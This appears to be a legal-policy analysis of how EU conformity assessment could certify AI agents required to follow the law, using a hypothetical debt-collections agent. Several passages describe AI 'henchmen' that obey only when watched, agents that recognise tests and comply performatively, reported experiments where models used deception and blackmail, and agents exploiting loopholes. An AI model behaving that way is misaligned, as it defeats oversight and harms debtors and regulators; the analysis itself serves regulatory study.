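# Conformity assessment routes for AI agents that must follow the law

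## Law-following duties for AI agents and the three ways to certify them

A conformity assessment is a procedure for showing that a product or system meets specified requirements. Makers of lifts, toys and medical devices must complete one before selling in the European Union, and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also requires one for some AI systems.

A group of lawyers has proposed requiring AI agents in high-stakes work to refuse to break the law, even when the person they work for tells them to. AI agents are AI systems that pursue goals by taking actions, such as sending messages, making payments or running software, with limited human direction. A legality mandate is a legal duty on someone to ensure that an agent's design leads it to obey a stated body of law, whatever its instructions.

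Such a mandate does little unless somebody can tell which agents meet it. The provider, which develops the agent and puts it on the market, could check the agent and declare it compliant (self-assessment). A notified body, an independent organisation designated by an EU member state for such work, could review it. Or a public authority could decide whether to permit the agent before anyone deploys it (government pre-approval). EU product law developed its procedures around fairly definite requirements, such as the load a lift must carry. It is much less clear whether any of the three routes can certify something as open-ended as obeying the law.

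A hypothetical collections agent recovers consumer debts by message and telephone in two EU countries. One company, the provider, built and sells it, and a lender, the deployer, uses it in its own business. Some of the quickest ways to recover the lender's money are illegal, such as threatening a legal step that the lender has no right to take. If the lender tells the agent to do whatever works, the agent can't always obey both the lender and the law.

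### Loyal agents and "AI henchmen"

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 Fordham Law Review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, is the main statement of the proposal. It defines a loyal AI agent as one that consistently follows the instructions of its principal, the person or organisation for whom it acts, and acts for the principal's benefit. Loyalty alone doesn't determine whether an agent will commit a crime that would serve its principal. A law-following agent refuses, while an "AI henchman" weighs the legal consequences against the benefits and breaks the law whenever the principal would gain on balance.

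A competent henchman would still obey most laws most of the time. The web version of *Law-Following AI* (2025) compares it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because the risk from a traffic stop far outweighs the minutes saved by speeding. This makes agents harder to certify. A collections agent built as a henchman would follow the law on recorded calls, and presumably in any test it recognised as a test, and would behave differently from a law-following agent only where it expected nobody to notice.

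The worry is greatest in government. A short version of the argument, published in Lawfare, uses a hypothetical from Justice Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States*, in which a president orders a Navy commando unit to kill a political rival. Human soldiers have a legal duty to refuse, and they know that a court may punish them if they don't. An AI henchman does not fear punishment, so replacing the soldiers with one would remove that check.

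Existing law puts duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* compares telling AIs to follow the law with telling cows to do so, since the command is empty if no law applies to them. O'Keefe and colleagues propose making agents "legal actors", entities that bear duties without holding any rights. A legislature can avoid this by putting the duty on the provider, but it must still specify which rules the agent has to follow as if it were bound by them.

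O'Keefe and his co-authors would have agents read and reason about law in its ordinary wording, as current models already can, and consult human lawyers in hard cases. Earlier writers imagined engineers translating a handful of rules into code. The proposal doesn't require perfect obedience. It treats central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs) as much more important than niche rules, and it would let an agent sometimes take an action that the agent judges might be illegal. This is sensible, since human professionals do the same every day, but it means that an assessor can't simply fail every agent that commits a violation.

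The paper bases the duties of AI agents on law rather than ethics, mostly because people agree far more about where to find the law than about what is right, and because courts exist to settle disputes over its meaning. It adds that democratically enacted law is a more legitimate constraint than a company's own choice of values, but accepts that following the law won't always be enough.

### Who would owe the duty, and when the state would enforce it

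The part of the article on implementation is short, and its authors call it preliminary. They note that a duty could attach to four activities (developing, possessing, deploying or using an agent) and they offer a sample rule for each:

- A developer must take reasonable care to ensure that the agent is law-following.
- Nobody may knowingly possess an agent that isn't, outside listed exceptions.
- Whoever deploys such an agent is strictly liable, which means liable without proof of fault.
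- Whoever knowingly uses one is liable.

In the article, "deploy" means roughly making an agent available for others to use, which is closer to the provider's role under the AI Act. An AI Act deployer, such as the lender with its collections agent, is a user in the article's terms.

A developer who owes reasonable care could offer a certificate as evidence of diligence. Under strict liability, a certificate would not be a defence unless the statute made it one.

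The state can enforce any of these duties after an agent has broken the law. Milder options include treating the use of an AI henchman as negligence in itself. Harsher ones include punitive damages for reckless developers, and civil penalties even where nobody was harmed. One proposal is for the US Congress to let people harmed by federal AI henchmen sue the government, by removing immunities that block similar suits over human officials.

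They doubt that this would be enough when the stakes are high. Illegal acts by a sophisticated agent may be hard to detect, and a victim may struggle to prove what caused the harm. Some companies will be unable to pay, or will have arranged their affairs so that nobody can collect. Their main concern is that immunities and indemnities make lawsuits a weak threat against governments and officials.

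For some high-stakes settings, the article proposes developing a technical method to evaluate how law-following an agent is. Every agent intended for such a setting would be evaluated before deployment, and permission to deploy it would depend on "achieving some minimal score". Any such threshold can certify an agent that fails the duty (a false pass) or reject one that meets it (a false refusal). Raising the score makes false passes less likely but false refusals more likely. The article doesn't set a score or, for the general scheme, settle who would run the evaluation. A provider, a notified body or an authority could do it, and their incentives would be quite different.

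The authors are "most enthusiastic" about imposing this requirement on agents in government roles where lawlessness would threaten life, liberty or the rule of law. They are uncertain about imposing it on private companies. They see a clear preliminary case for doing so, since the state has an interest in seeing its most basic laws obeyed. But they fear that approval on the model of the US Food and Drug Administration, with developers proving safety to a regulator before release, could seriously damage innovation and personal liberty if badly designed. They also mention lighter rules, under which a private developer might have to disclose which laws its agents are instructed to follow and how reliably they do so, or write and assess a plan for managing the risk. The collections agent can do real harm to people with little money, but it is a private tool, so it falls in the category about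 which the authors are uncertain.

Later discussion has mostly left this asymmetry in place. More than forty scholars met in Cambridge in August 2025, and *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that they disagreed over whether liability could discipline private users of AI agents. Optimists pointed to existing rules that hold employers and corporations liable for those who act for them. Sceptics replied that insurers will end up paying, and that insurance seems not to have improved practice much in the comparable field of cybersecurity. Few participants contested that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters government employees.

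Workshop participants also objected that agents that always comply would amount to near-perfect enforcement, which people resent even for laws they support, such as speed limits. Rules that legislators never expected anyone to apply strictly would suddenly be strictly enforced. This objection applies more strongly to private uses.

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026), one of the article's authors concedes another limit: law always has gaps, clever AI systems will be good at finding them, and a law-following agent may exploit loopholes freely because they are legal. As a remedy, the paper proposes that Congress approve specific high-risk government deployments one at a time.

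### The state of the law in late 2026

No enacted general mandate for AI agents to follow the law had been found by early December 2026, though one may exist, because the available surveys are partial. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed only one enacted US federal statute as of 3 August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful models, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Delaware is considering a bill that would let AI agents manage companies (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026). In China, three government bodies issued guidelines in May 2026 to promote the standardised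 application and innovative development of AI agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026).

EU law contains a similar but narrower duty. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this, as well as any other system for which such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider has not built in reasonable and adequate safeguards. The second part of the ban is a duty to design a system so that it won't do a specified illegal thing when a user asks. This duty has applied since 2 December 2026. A legality mandate would go much further, extending the same idea from two kinds of material to a whole body of law.

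### How EU product law works

Since the mid-1980s most EU product laws have followed one pattern. The legislature writes essential requirements, which state a result and leave the technical means open. The AI Act, for example, requires an appropriate level of accuracy from certain systems without giving a figure. European standards bodies then write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a product that meets such a standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

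The provider next compiles technical documentation and carries out the conformity assessment, with or without outside help depending on the product. If the product passes, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking legal responsibility for the claim that the product complies. It then affixes the CE marking, the two letters found on chargers and toys, which can be digital for software. For many products, no official has checked the product or its documentation, although many buyers take the marking for a government seal of approval.

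The marking gives a product access to the whole EU market. State control comes mostly afterwards, from market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale and can restrict or withdraw them. For many AI agents, this authority will be the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Under the 2026 amendments, it alone supervises systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, including AI in regulated products.

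The AI Act applies this machinery chiefly to high-risk AI systems, the categories subject to its main design requirements. Those requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Union's amending regulation describes the risks they address as inherent to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack. The requirements don't include general obedience to the law, so a provider can satisfy all of them and still sell an agent that breaks debt-collection law when instructed to, though the deployer or the provider may then be liable under other rules.

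### The three routes

In self-assessment, known in the AI Act as internal control, the provider examines its own system and signs the declaration. The route is quick and cheap because no outsider needs to see the system before it reaches the market. However, the provider judges its own system and has the strongest interest in its passing.

In a notified body review, an outside organization can withhold the certificate. It examines the technical documentation and the provider's quality management system, the procedures the company uses to design, test and monitor its products. The provider chooses and pays the notified body, so the body is only partly independent.

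Under government pre-approval, deployment is illegal until an authority permits it, as with medicines. The AI Act has no general route of this type. The closest it has is for certain biometric systems used by police, immigration and asylum authorities or EU institutions, where a market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

### Which route Article 43 assigns

A provider of a high-risk system usually can't choose freely among these procedures. *Article 43*, on the European Commission's AI Act help site, sets out the original rule, and the July 2026 amendment replaced the article's third paragraph. The combined rules are as follows.

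| Type of high-risk system | Conformity assessment | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1): remote identification, categorisation of people, emotion recognition | The provider may choose self-assessment or a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body. | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses (Annex III, points 2 to 8), such as education, employment, credit scoring, law enforcement | Self-assessment | 2 December 2027 |
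| AI in products under the laws in Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices, lifts and toys | The procedure in the product's own law, extended to the AI Act's requirements and, since the 2026 amendment, expressly to the quality management system | 2 August 2028 |

Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission adopts when standards are missing. For biometrics, if a standard appears in the Official Journal with a restriction, the notified body has to assess only the restricted part.

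The first two rows differ in what happens when no standard exists for meeting a requirement. Providers of biometric systems must then go to an outside reviewer, while providers of the other listed uses assess themselves whether or not a standard exists. A drafter who wants to add a legality mandate to the AI Act would have to choose between these two models. Because there is no standard for obeying the law, that choice would determine whether agents need outside review or their providers assess them. The Commission can also move the uses in the second row to notified-body review by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, after considering how well self-assessment has protected people and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

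The third row changed most in 2026. Besides adding the quality management system to the assessment, the European Union's amending regulation made four adjustments:

- Notified bodies that already assess products under a Section A law may assess the AI in them too, if their competence for this formed part of their earlier vetting. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.
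- Adding a high-risk AI component doesn't by itself force a manufacturer into outside review. Where the product's own law lets a manufacturer who follows harmonised standards assess itself, that option survives, on condition that standards or common specifications also cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
- A system that falls under both Annex I, Section A and Annex III follows the product law's procedure.
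- Machinery has left Section A altogether. The Commission must write corresponding AI requirements into the separate Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Whichever row applies, a substantial modification of the system triggers a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

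### When the rules apply, and to whom

The original AI Act would have applied the high-risk rules from August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 for AI in products. The amending regulation moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, confirms both dates and notes that most of the standards were still in development. At the end of 2026, no provider has had to take a system through Article 43, so nobody knows from experience how well its procedures work on AI.

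Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

An agent outside the high-risk categories needs no conformity assessment under the AI Act. Its provider may still have other duties. The Act has transparency rules for systems that interact with people, and a separate EU regulation covers the cybersecurity of products with digital elements and has its own assessment procedures.

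The collections agent is probably in this position. Recovering debts is not one of the uses in Annex III, and the agent isn't part of a regulated product. If it also scored consumers' creditworthiness, it would become high-risk and be subject to self-assessment. If it inferred fear or anger from a debtor's voice, it would fall under the biometrics row, and a notified body might have to examine it. Neither function has much to do with whether the agent will threaten someone unlawfully when the lender tells it to. A legality mandate that relied on the existing categories would miss this agent, so its drafters would have to define which agents need an assessment.

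## Writing a legality duty that an assessor can check

If a legislature wants agents like the collections agent to be assessed, it must also specify what the assessor has to find. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) starts its analysis from the EU definition, in which conformity assessment presupposes "specified requirements". A lift inspector can look up the rated load and test the lift with it, but a duty to "obey the law" contains no similar specification for an inspector of AI agents.

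### Why "obey the law" specifies so little

Suppose the collections agent contacts debtors about a million times a year. It can send messages, make calls, agree payment plans, buy data to trace people who have moved, and prepare court claims. One debtor borrowed €900 in country A, stopped paying six years ago and now lives in country B. The agent writes that the lender will take her to court unless she pays by Friday. Nobody can tell whether this message is legal from its text alone.

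Suppose both countries ban "undue pressure" on debtors. Legislatures use open terms like this because they can't foresee every tactic, and two competent lawyers could disagree about whether the Friday deadline counts. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent might settle such questions by predicting how a court would rule, excluding illegitimate ways of swaying the court, such as hiding evidence. They concede that some legal questions are unlikely ever to reach a court. They have government in mind, but the same is presumably true of disputes over €900, and without rulings an assessor can't check the predictions.

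An assessor could instead test the agent's sense of "undue" against human opinion. In their report on the Cambridge workshop, O'Keefe and colleagues describe research in which language models judged negligence much as human jurors do, giving more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness. In other comparisons, models and people differed, sometimes depending on the model. An assessor who used this test would be certifying that the agent agrees with a panel of people, who may be wrong about the law.

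The two countries' laws may also differ. If a lender has five years to sue in country A and ten in country B, it may be able to carry out the threat only under country B's law, and the contract or the debtor's new address may determine which law applies. The workshop report lists dependence on jurisdiction as an inherent limit of many legal evaluations, so good results on country A's law are weak evidence of compliance with country B's. Sometimes an agent can't satisfy both laws, for instance if one country requires collectors to keep recordings of calls that the other requires them to delete.

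Many offences depend on the offender's mental state. The message might be a crime only if the sender knows that the lender never sues over small debts, and it is unclear what "knows" means for an AI agent.

Finally, the law changes. If country B shortens its limit to five years in March, an agent that passed in January may start sending illegal threats without any change to its software. The AI Act requires a new assessment when a system is substantially modified, but an amendment to debt law doesn't modify the system. O'Keefe and his co-authors expect agents to look up current law for themselves. That would help, but the assessor would then have to certify that the agent can keep up with the law, which is harder to test than knowledge of a fixed text. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the more distant problem that law made by and for humans may be a poor fit for much more capable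 agents, and that such agents may come to help make it.

### What the AI Act's assessment covers

The AI Act avoids these difficulties because it doesn't certify legality. The European Commission's *Article 3* limits the definition of conformity assessment to the design requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Section 2. The closest Section 2 comes to general legality is its data rules, which require providers to look for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.

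Under *Recital 63* of the EU AI Act, classifying a system as high-risk does not mean that using it is legal under other EU law or compatible national law, such as laws on data protection or the use of polygraphs and emotion detectors. The recital doesn't mention passing the assessment, but the same conclusion holds for a system that has passed, because the assessor never looked at those other laws.

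A collections agent that also scored creditworthiness would eventually carry a CE marking, and a lender that took the marking as evidence that the agent collects debts legally would be mistaken. A legality mandate would therefore have to add a new requirement to the assessment, and the drafter could word it in at least five ways:

- **(a)** The provider shall ensure that the agent breaks no law.
- **(b)** The provider shall ensure that the agent obeys the laws listed in an annex.
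- **(c)** The provider shall take reasonable and adequate measures to prevent the violations listed in an annex.
- **(d)** The provider shall ensure that the agent commits the listed violations at no more than a stated rate.
- **(e)** The provider shall maintain a process for identifying the law that applies to the agent, testing the agent against it and correcting violations.

### Draft (a): break no law

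An assessor can check this draft only by looking for violations. One clear violation is enough to fail the agent, but finding none proves much less. If an agent commits no violation in *n* independent test conversations, the assessor can be 95% confident only that its true violation rate is below about 3/*n*, because an agent with that rate would still have a 5% chance of a clean record. After 3,000 clean conversations, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, which for the collections agent means 1,000 illegal contacts a year. This bound also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the agent can't tell them apart.

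If the duty is to obey every law, an assessor would miss violations of any law they didn't think to test, which is most of the law. Nearly every pass would be false, since an agent with a million contacts a year will surely break some rule. The assessor would have to either refuse every agent or apply some other, unwritten standard.

Draft (a) is also the most exposed to the workshop participants' objection that legislators never intended perfect compliance. The workshop report gives the example of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, whose neglected rules would start being enforced if regulators moved from selective enforcement to automatically monitoring the whole internet. Country B might have an old rule, which every human collector ignores, that payment reminders must be sent on paper. Under draft (a), the agent would have to post hundreds of thousands of letters.

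O'Keefe and colleagues can reply that their proposal already allows for some legal risk, and they add that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. This is a good answer for doubtful cases, such as the Friday deadline, but a weaker one for the paper rule, where the law is clear and the agent would certainly be breaking it, even though nobody minds. The drafter can solve that problem only by leaving the rule out of the duty, which means replacing draft (a) with a list.

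The requirement also has to state a tolerance for legal risk, or each assessor will invent one. The statute could, for example, forbid any action that the agent estimates to be more than 20% likely to be illegal, with a lower threshold for serious crimes. An assessor could then compare the agent's estimates with those of experienced lawyers on the same facts. This would still leave a problem that O'Keefe and his co-authors mention, which is how to distinguish a good-faith reading of the law from a rationalisation, such as an estimate of 19% chosen so that the agent can send the message.

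### Draft (b): obey a listed set of laws

With a list, the assessor can at least write test cases for each law on it. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a set of such tests for EU law, in areas including data protection, discrimination and scientific integrity. Each test is an innocent request that an agent can carry out legally or illegally, and the benchmark measures how often the agent acts illegally. The team published a sample but kept a test set private so that developers can't train their models on it.

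Such a test would cover a lender who only asks the agent to find a debtor's new address. It wouldn't show what the agent does when the lender asks for something illegal, which is the case that matters most for a legality mandate. An assessor would also need tests with illegal instructions, and some with instructions that only hint at breaking the law, such as "do whatever works".

The assessment doesn't test compliance with any law left off the list. If the annex covers consumer credit and data protection but omits the law against impersonating officials, the agent can pass and then sign its messages as a bailiff. The drafter must also decide whether the list means each law as it stood on the day of the assessment or as later amended. A fixed text is easier to test, but it would require the agent to follow a rule even after its repeal. A sensible statute would therefore refer to the laws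 as amended and accept that certificates will become out of date.

An agent may also obey the words of a listed law while defeating its purpose. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that this creates a dilemma for the whole proposal. An agent that aims at the letter of the law will look for the nearest tactic that the wording doesn't block. For example, if the law caps calls at three a week, the agent might make three calls and send forty texts. An agent that aims at the spirit of the law has to work out what the rule is for, and on this argument that requires the same contested moral judgments that law-following was supposed to avoid. The first half of the argument is convincing, but the second goes too far. Courts and compliance officers read rules in light of their purpose every day without agreeing on a moral theory, and the purpose of a cap on calls is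 clear. Because agents may evade a law in this way, the test cases for draft (b) must include evasions, and somebody has to decide in advance which ones count as violations.

The most troubling false pass comes from an agent that obeys because it recognises the test, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". The paper relies on other teams' experiments, in which models adjusted their behaviour when they appeared to recognise an evaluation, or resorted to deception and blackmail without being told to, sometimes despite explicit prohibitions. None of these experiments was about debt collection, but they show that an assessor can't treat conduct in a test as a fair sample of conduct in use. Hernandez Delgado proposes monitoring after deployment and a benchmark to detect agents whose compliance depends on context. Drafts (a) and (d) have the same problem because they also depend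 on testing behaviour.

### Listing offences without the mental state

A list also gives the drafter a chance to rewrite the offences. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss several ways of finding a mental state in an AI agent. A court could infer one from outside facts, for instance by treating any information a user gave the agent during a task as something the agent "knows", and the user's instructions as evidence of what it "intends". It could read the written reasoning that many models produce before they act. It might one day use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Or it could weigh all of this evidence together, as one scholar has proposed for corporations, which also lack minds of their own.

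Alternatively, the law could drop the mental-state requirement. O'Keefe and his co-authors give the example of a misdemeanour that consists of knowingly or recklessly making a false or misleading written statement to obtain property. Even if an AI agent can't have the required knowledge or recklessness, it can still make the statement. An agent that never makes such a statement complies with the law in the sense that matters to the public. They suggest that a legislature could write a separate criminal code for AI agents, in which offences have no mental-state elements, or only objective counterparts of them. In one version, the agent commits the offence if a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

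The purely external version is much easier for an assessor to apply, because it only requires comparing the agent's message with the facts. But mental-state elements also protect people who make honest mistakes. If the lender's file wrongly records the €900 debt as two years old, the agent's threat to sue is false, and the agent has committed the external offence even though its design is not at fault. An assessor applying this version would wrongly refuse to certify some agents, and would hold agents to a stricter rule than human collectors. The reasonable-person version avoids this but brings back an open term.

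Interpretivism, which means attributing to a system whatever mental state best explains and predicts its behaviour, may offer a middle way. Most participants at the Cambridge workshop preferred some form of it for AI systems, although many remained sceptical of attributing any mental state to them. Under interpretivism, an assessor can test for knowledge by experiment. The assessor gives the agent the same case twice, once with a file showing that the lender regularly sues over small debts and once with a file showing that it never does. If the agent threatens court action both times, it is indifferent to whether the threat is true, which is close to what lawyers mean by recklessness.

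According to the workshop report, the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act's older prohibitions already interpret "purposefully manipulative techniques" to include manipulation by an AI system even when no human intended it.

### Draft (c): take reasonable and adequate measures

Draft (c) is the only one of the five that resembles a rule the EU has already enacted for AI systems. That rule, a 2026 ban, covers systems that generate non-consensual intimate images (Article 5(1)(ba)) or child sexual abuse material (Article 5(1)(bb)). Article 5(1a) limits what providers and deployers are responsible for. The provider of a system that isn't built to generate such material must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards only if the output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification. The safeguards must reliably prevent the output and correct misuse that people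 observe or report.

Under Recital 12 of the European Union's amending regulation, measures must be reasonable for the specific system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, taking into account known and foreseeable misuse. Examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Providers that keep control of a system, for instance by running it on their own platform, may also have to monitor and report misuse.

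The recital is softer than the article, which requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output. A recital can guide the reading of an article but can't override it, so it is unclear how much residual risk a provider may leave. The Commission is consulting on guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

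The ban also treats the mental element differently for providers and deployers. The test for a provider's safeguards is objective, because it depends on what was foreseeable and what the system can be made to do again. A deployer breaks the ban only by using the system for the purpose of making the material, so accidental generation doesn't count. This division is useful because an authority has to look for a purpose only in a person or a company, as courts are used to doing, and never in the software.

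A legality mandate could copy this structure. The provider of the collections agent would have to install safeguards against foreseeable illegal instructions, and the lender would be liable if it used the agent in order to make illegal threats. The phrase about technical modification would also work well here, making the provider responsible for what a lender can achieve by typing instructions, but probably not for what it could achieve by retraining the model.

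The EU does not require anybody to check the safeguards beforehand, so a provider can put an image generator on the market without showing them to a notified body or an authority. Enforcement comes afterwards, and *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The word "reproducible" makes this later enforcement more workable, because an investigator can demonstrate reproducibility by entering the same request several times. Since no prior check is required, Article 5(1a) is a precedent for the wording of draft (c) but not for certifying it.

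If a legislature did want a prior assessment, the assessor could review the provider's list of foreseeable misuses, try to bypass its safeguards, and compare them with those of similar products. Testers would need legal protection for the bypass attempts. Recital 13 treats testing an AI system's compliance with the ban, including by red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave), as a legitimate reason for handling child abuse material, where national law allows such a defence. Most tests of the collections agent would need only simulated debtors, but an assessor who checks whether an agent will break into a computer or buy stolen data may need similar protection.

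Safeguards will be harder to judge for debt collection than for images. A filter can often recognise a prohibited image from its content, although it can't determine whether the person consented. Under recital 12, systems intended for intimate images should therefore have a means of collecting and proving consent. The threat to sue looks the same whether the debt is two years old or six. The state of the art is also less developed for debt collection, so assessors have less to compare safeguards with. Someone has to define what counts as adequate for each listed violation, and the rules on harmonised standards govern who may do so.

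Under draft (c), a provider isn't in breach if no available measure would have stopped the violation. A false pass would be an agent whose safeguards look complete but miss an important way it could break the law. For example, a debt-collection agent refuses when the assessor tells it to threaten a debtor with violence, its filter blocks abusive words, and its documentation describes both measures accurately. After deployment, the lender tells the agent to do whatever works, and it sends 40,000 courteous messages about court action on debts that are too old to enforce in court. A single illegal message would prove the certificate wrong under draft (a), but under draft (c) someone must also show that a reasonable provider would have prevented the messages.

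### Draft (d): keep violations below an acceptable rate

Draft (d) limits how often an agent can break the law rather than requiring that it never does. British law already has a similar test for self-driving vehicles, which must have an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction. Once the rate is stated, an assessor can work out how many test cases are needed. To show with 95% confidence that the collections agent breaks the law in fewer than one contact in 10,000, the assessor needs about 30,000 test conversations without a violation, or more if the agent commits a few. Simulated debtors make that number feasible. The expensive part is deciding which conversations were illegal, which takes lawyers from both countries unless the assessor trusts another AI system to do it.

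The agent's rate of illegal acts depends heavily on the denominator. Most of its million contacts are routine reminders that give it no real opportunity to break the law. Suppose that 10,000 of them do, such as those involving an old debt and a frightened debtor, and that the agent acts illegally in 10% of those. Its rate is then one in ten per opportunity but only one in 1,000 per contact. A provider will prefer to count contacts. A drafter should define the rate per opportunity, even though assessors may argue about what counts as one.

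A single rate also counts a call at the wrong hour the same as an act of extortion, so the annex would have to set different rates for different violations. A parliament seems very unlikely to vote for any rate above zero for the most serious violations, and a rate of zero brings back the problems of draft (a).

One way to avoid having to choose and defend a figure is to compare agents with people. The workshop report describes a proposal under which an AI system behaves unreasonably if it causes injury more often than all actors, human and AI together, who engage in the same conduct. But the comparison needs reliable figures on how often human collectors break the law, and complaints will undercount violations because many debtors don't know the rules or are too ashamed to complain. If the human figure is too low, good agents will fail. Some workshop participants worried instead that matching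 people is too low a standard for systems that ought to do better.

An assessment can miss violations that are rare or concentrated on one group. An agent with a low average violation rate may commit all its violations against people who speak the local language badly. Approving that agent would be a false pass, and so would approving one whose rate was low only because the test conversations were easier than real ones or because it recognised them as tests.

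### Draft (e): maintain a compliance process

Assessors have the most experience with requirements like draft (e). They would read the provider's procedures, interview its staff, and check records to see whether the company does what its manual describes. The AI Act's quality management system is a model for this kind of requirement. Draft (e) also works best when the law changes, because it requires the company to notice the amendment in country B, retest the agent and correct it. An assessor can ask to see what the company did the last time a law changed.

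The process could include tests with public results. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests, for example, that providers of AI coding agents could be required to test periodically for compliance with intellectual property law and publish the results. It also recommends measuring compliance separately for different uses and jurisdictions. The provider of the collections agent might publish results for each country every quarter, and debt-advice charities could compare them with the complaints they receive.

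A duty to maintain a process can leave the agent's own conduct unchecked. If the provider's staff discover the threats about old debts in May, record them properly, pass them to a lawyer and schedule a correction for January, the agent goes on sending the messages for eight months while every document is in order. An assessor who certifies this company hasn't necessarily made a mistake, since the company does maintain a process. A false pass in the strict sense would be certifying a company that keeps the records only for the assessor, for instance by testing an older version of the agent than the one it sells. If the drafter wants the slow company to fail as well, the statute must include a deadline for corrections, or a power to suspend the agent until the provider has made them.

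A statute can combine several drafts of the duty. For the collections agent, it could list a few grave acts, such as threatening violence or impersonating an official, and fail any agent that an assessor can induce to commit one. It could set maximum rates for frequent minor breaches, such as calls at the wrong hour. For open terms such as "undue pressure", where even lawyers disagree about what counts as a violation, an assessor may be able to check only for reasonable measures and a compliance process with deadlines.

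## Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Any statute that requires AI agents to follow the law will leave open details that an assessor needs, such as how many test conversations to run, who decides which of them were illegal, and what the agent should do when the law is unclear. EU product law leaves such details to harmonised standards. These standards are voluntary, but a provider that follows one gets the presumption of conformity.

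### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The Commission starts by sending a standardisation request to one or more of the three standards bodies that EU law recognises. Two of them, CEN and CENELEC, handle AI. They are private associations of national standards bodies, and in June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The Commission sent them a first request in 2023, before the AI Act became law, and an amended one in 2025.

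Experts appointed by the national bodies then write the standard by consensus. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said it had registered seven officials as observers on JTC 21. It said they do not vote or draft, but explain what the Act requires and point out early any problems that would stop the Commission from accepting the text. Anyone may comment on a finished draft in a public enquiry, and the national bodies then vote on it.

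Next, the Commission checks the standard against its request and against the Act. For the AI standards, it uses its own staff and a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and objectively verifiable. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. It should also avoid interpreting legal requirements. Each of these criteria would be hard for a standard on obeying the law to meet.

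The Commission can refuse to endorse a standard, but it can't rewrite the technical content. It has already concluded that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, doesn't satisfy the AI Act's rules on quality management, although many companies hoped it would. The Commission found that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in the purpose of their management systems. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives a provider no presumption of conformity.

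If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and only this citation gives it legal effect. A member state or the European Parliament can still object formally that the standard doesn't fully satisfy the requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

### What the presumption does, and how an authority rebuts it

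Article 40 of the AI Act creates the presumption of conformity, which applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission's 2025 request repeats this limit and adds that meeting part of a standard gives a presumption for the requirements covered by that part. For example, the collections agent would be high-risk if it also scored creditworthiness. If its provider applied only a cited standard on cybersecurity, an authority would have to presume that the agent's cybersecurity was adequate. The provider would still have to show by its own means that the agent's data, record-keeping and human oversight complied.

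An authority can rebut the presumption by showing that the agent doesn't meet the standard, for instance because the provider skipped half of the prescribed tests, or that the agent meets the standard but breaches the Act because the standard is deficient. Article 79 of the Act allows for both, since an authority that reports a non-compliant system to the Commission and the other member states must indicate whether the system failed the requirements or the standard had shortcomings. Faulting the standard has wider consequences because it casts doubt on every other product that relied on it. Under Article 82, an authority can also act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

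The presumption is worth more when a breach is harder to prove. An inspector who doubts a lift can load it and see whether it holds. But if a cited standard covered "undue pressure" in debt collection, and an authority received 300 complaints about messages that complied with it, the authority would have to prove that the standard fell short of what debt law requires. Lenders and AI companies would have helped to write that standard.

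### Avoiding the notified body

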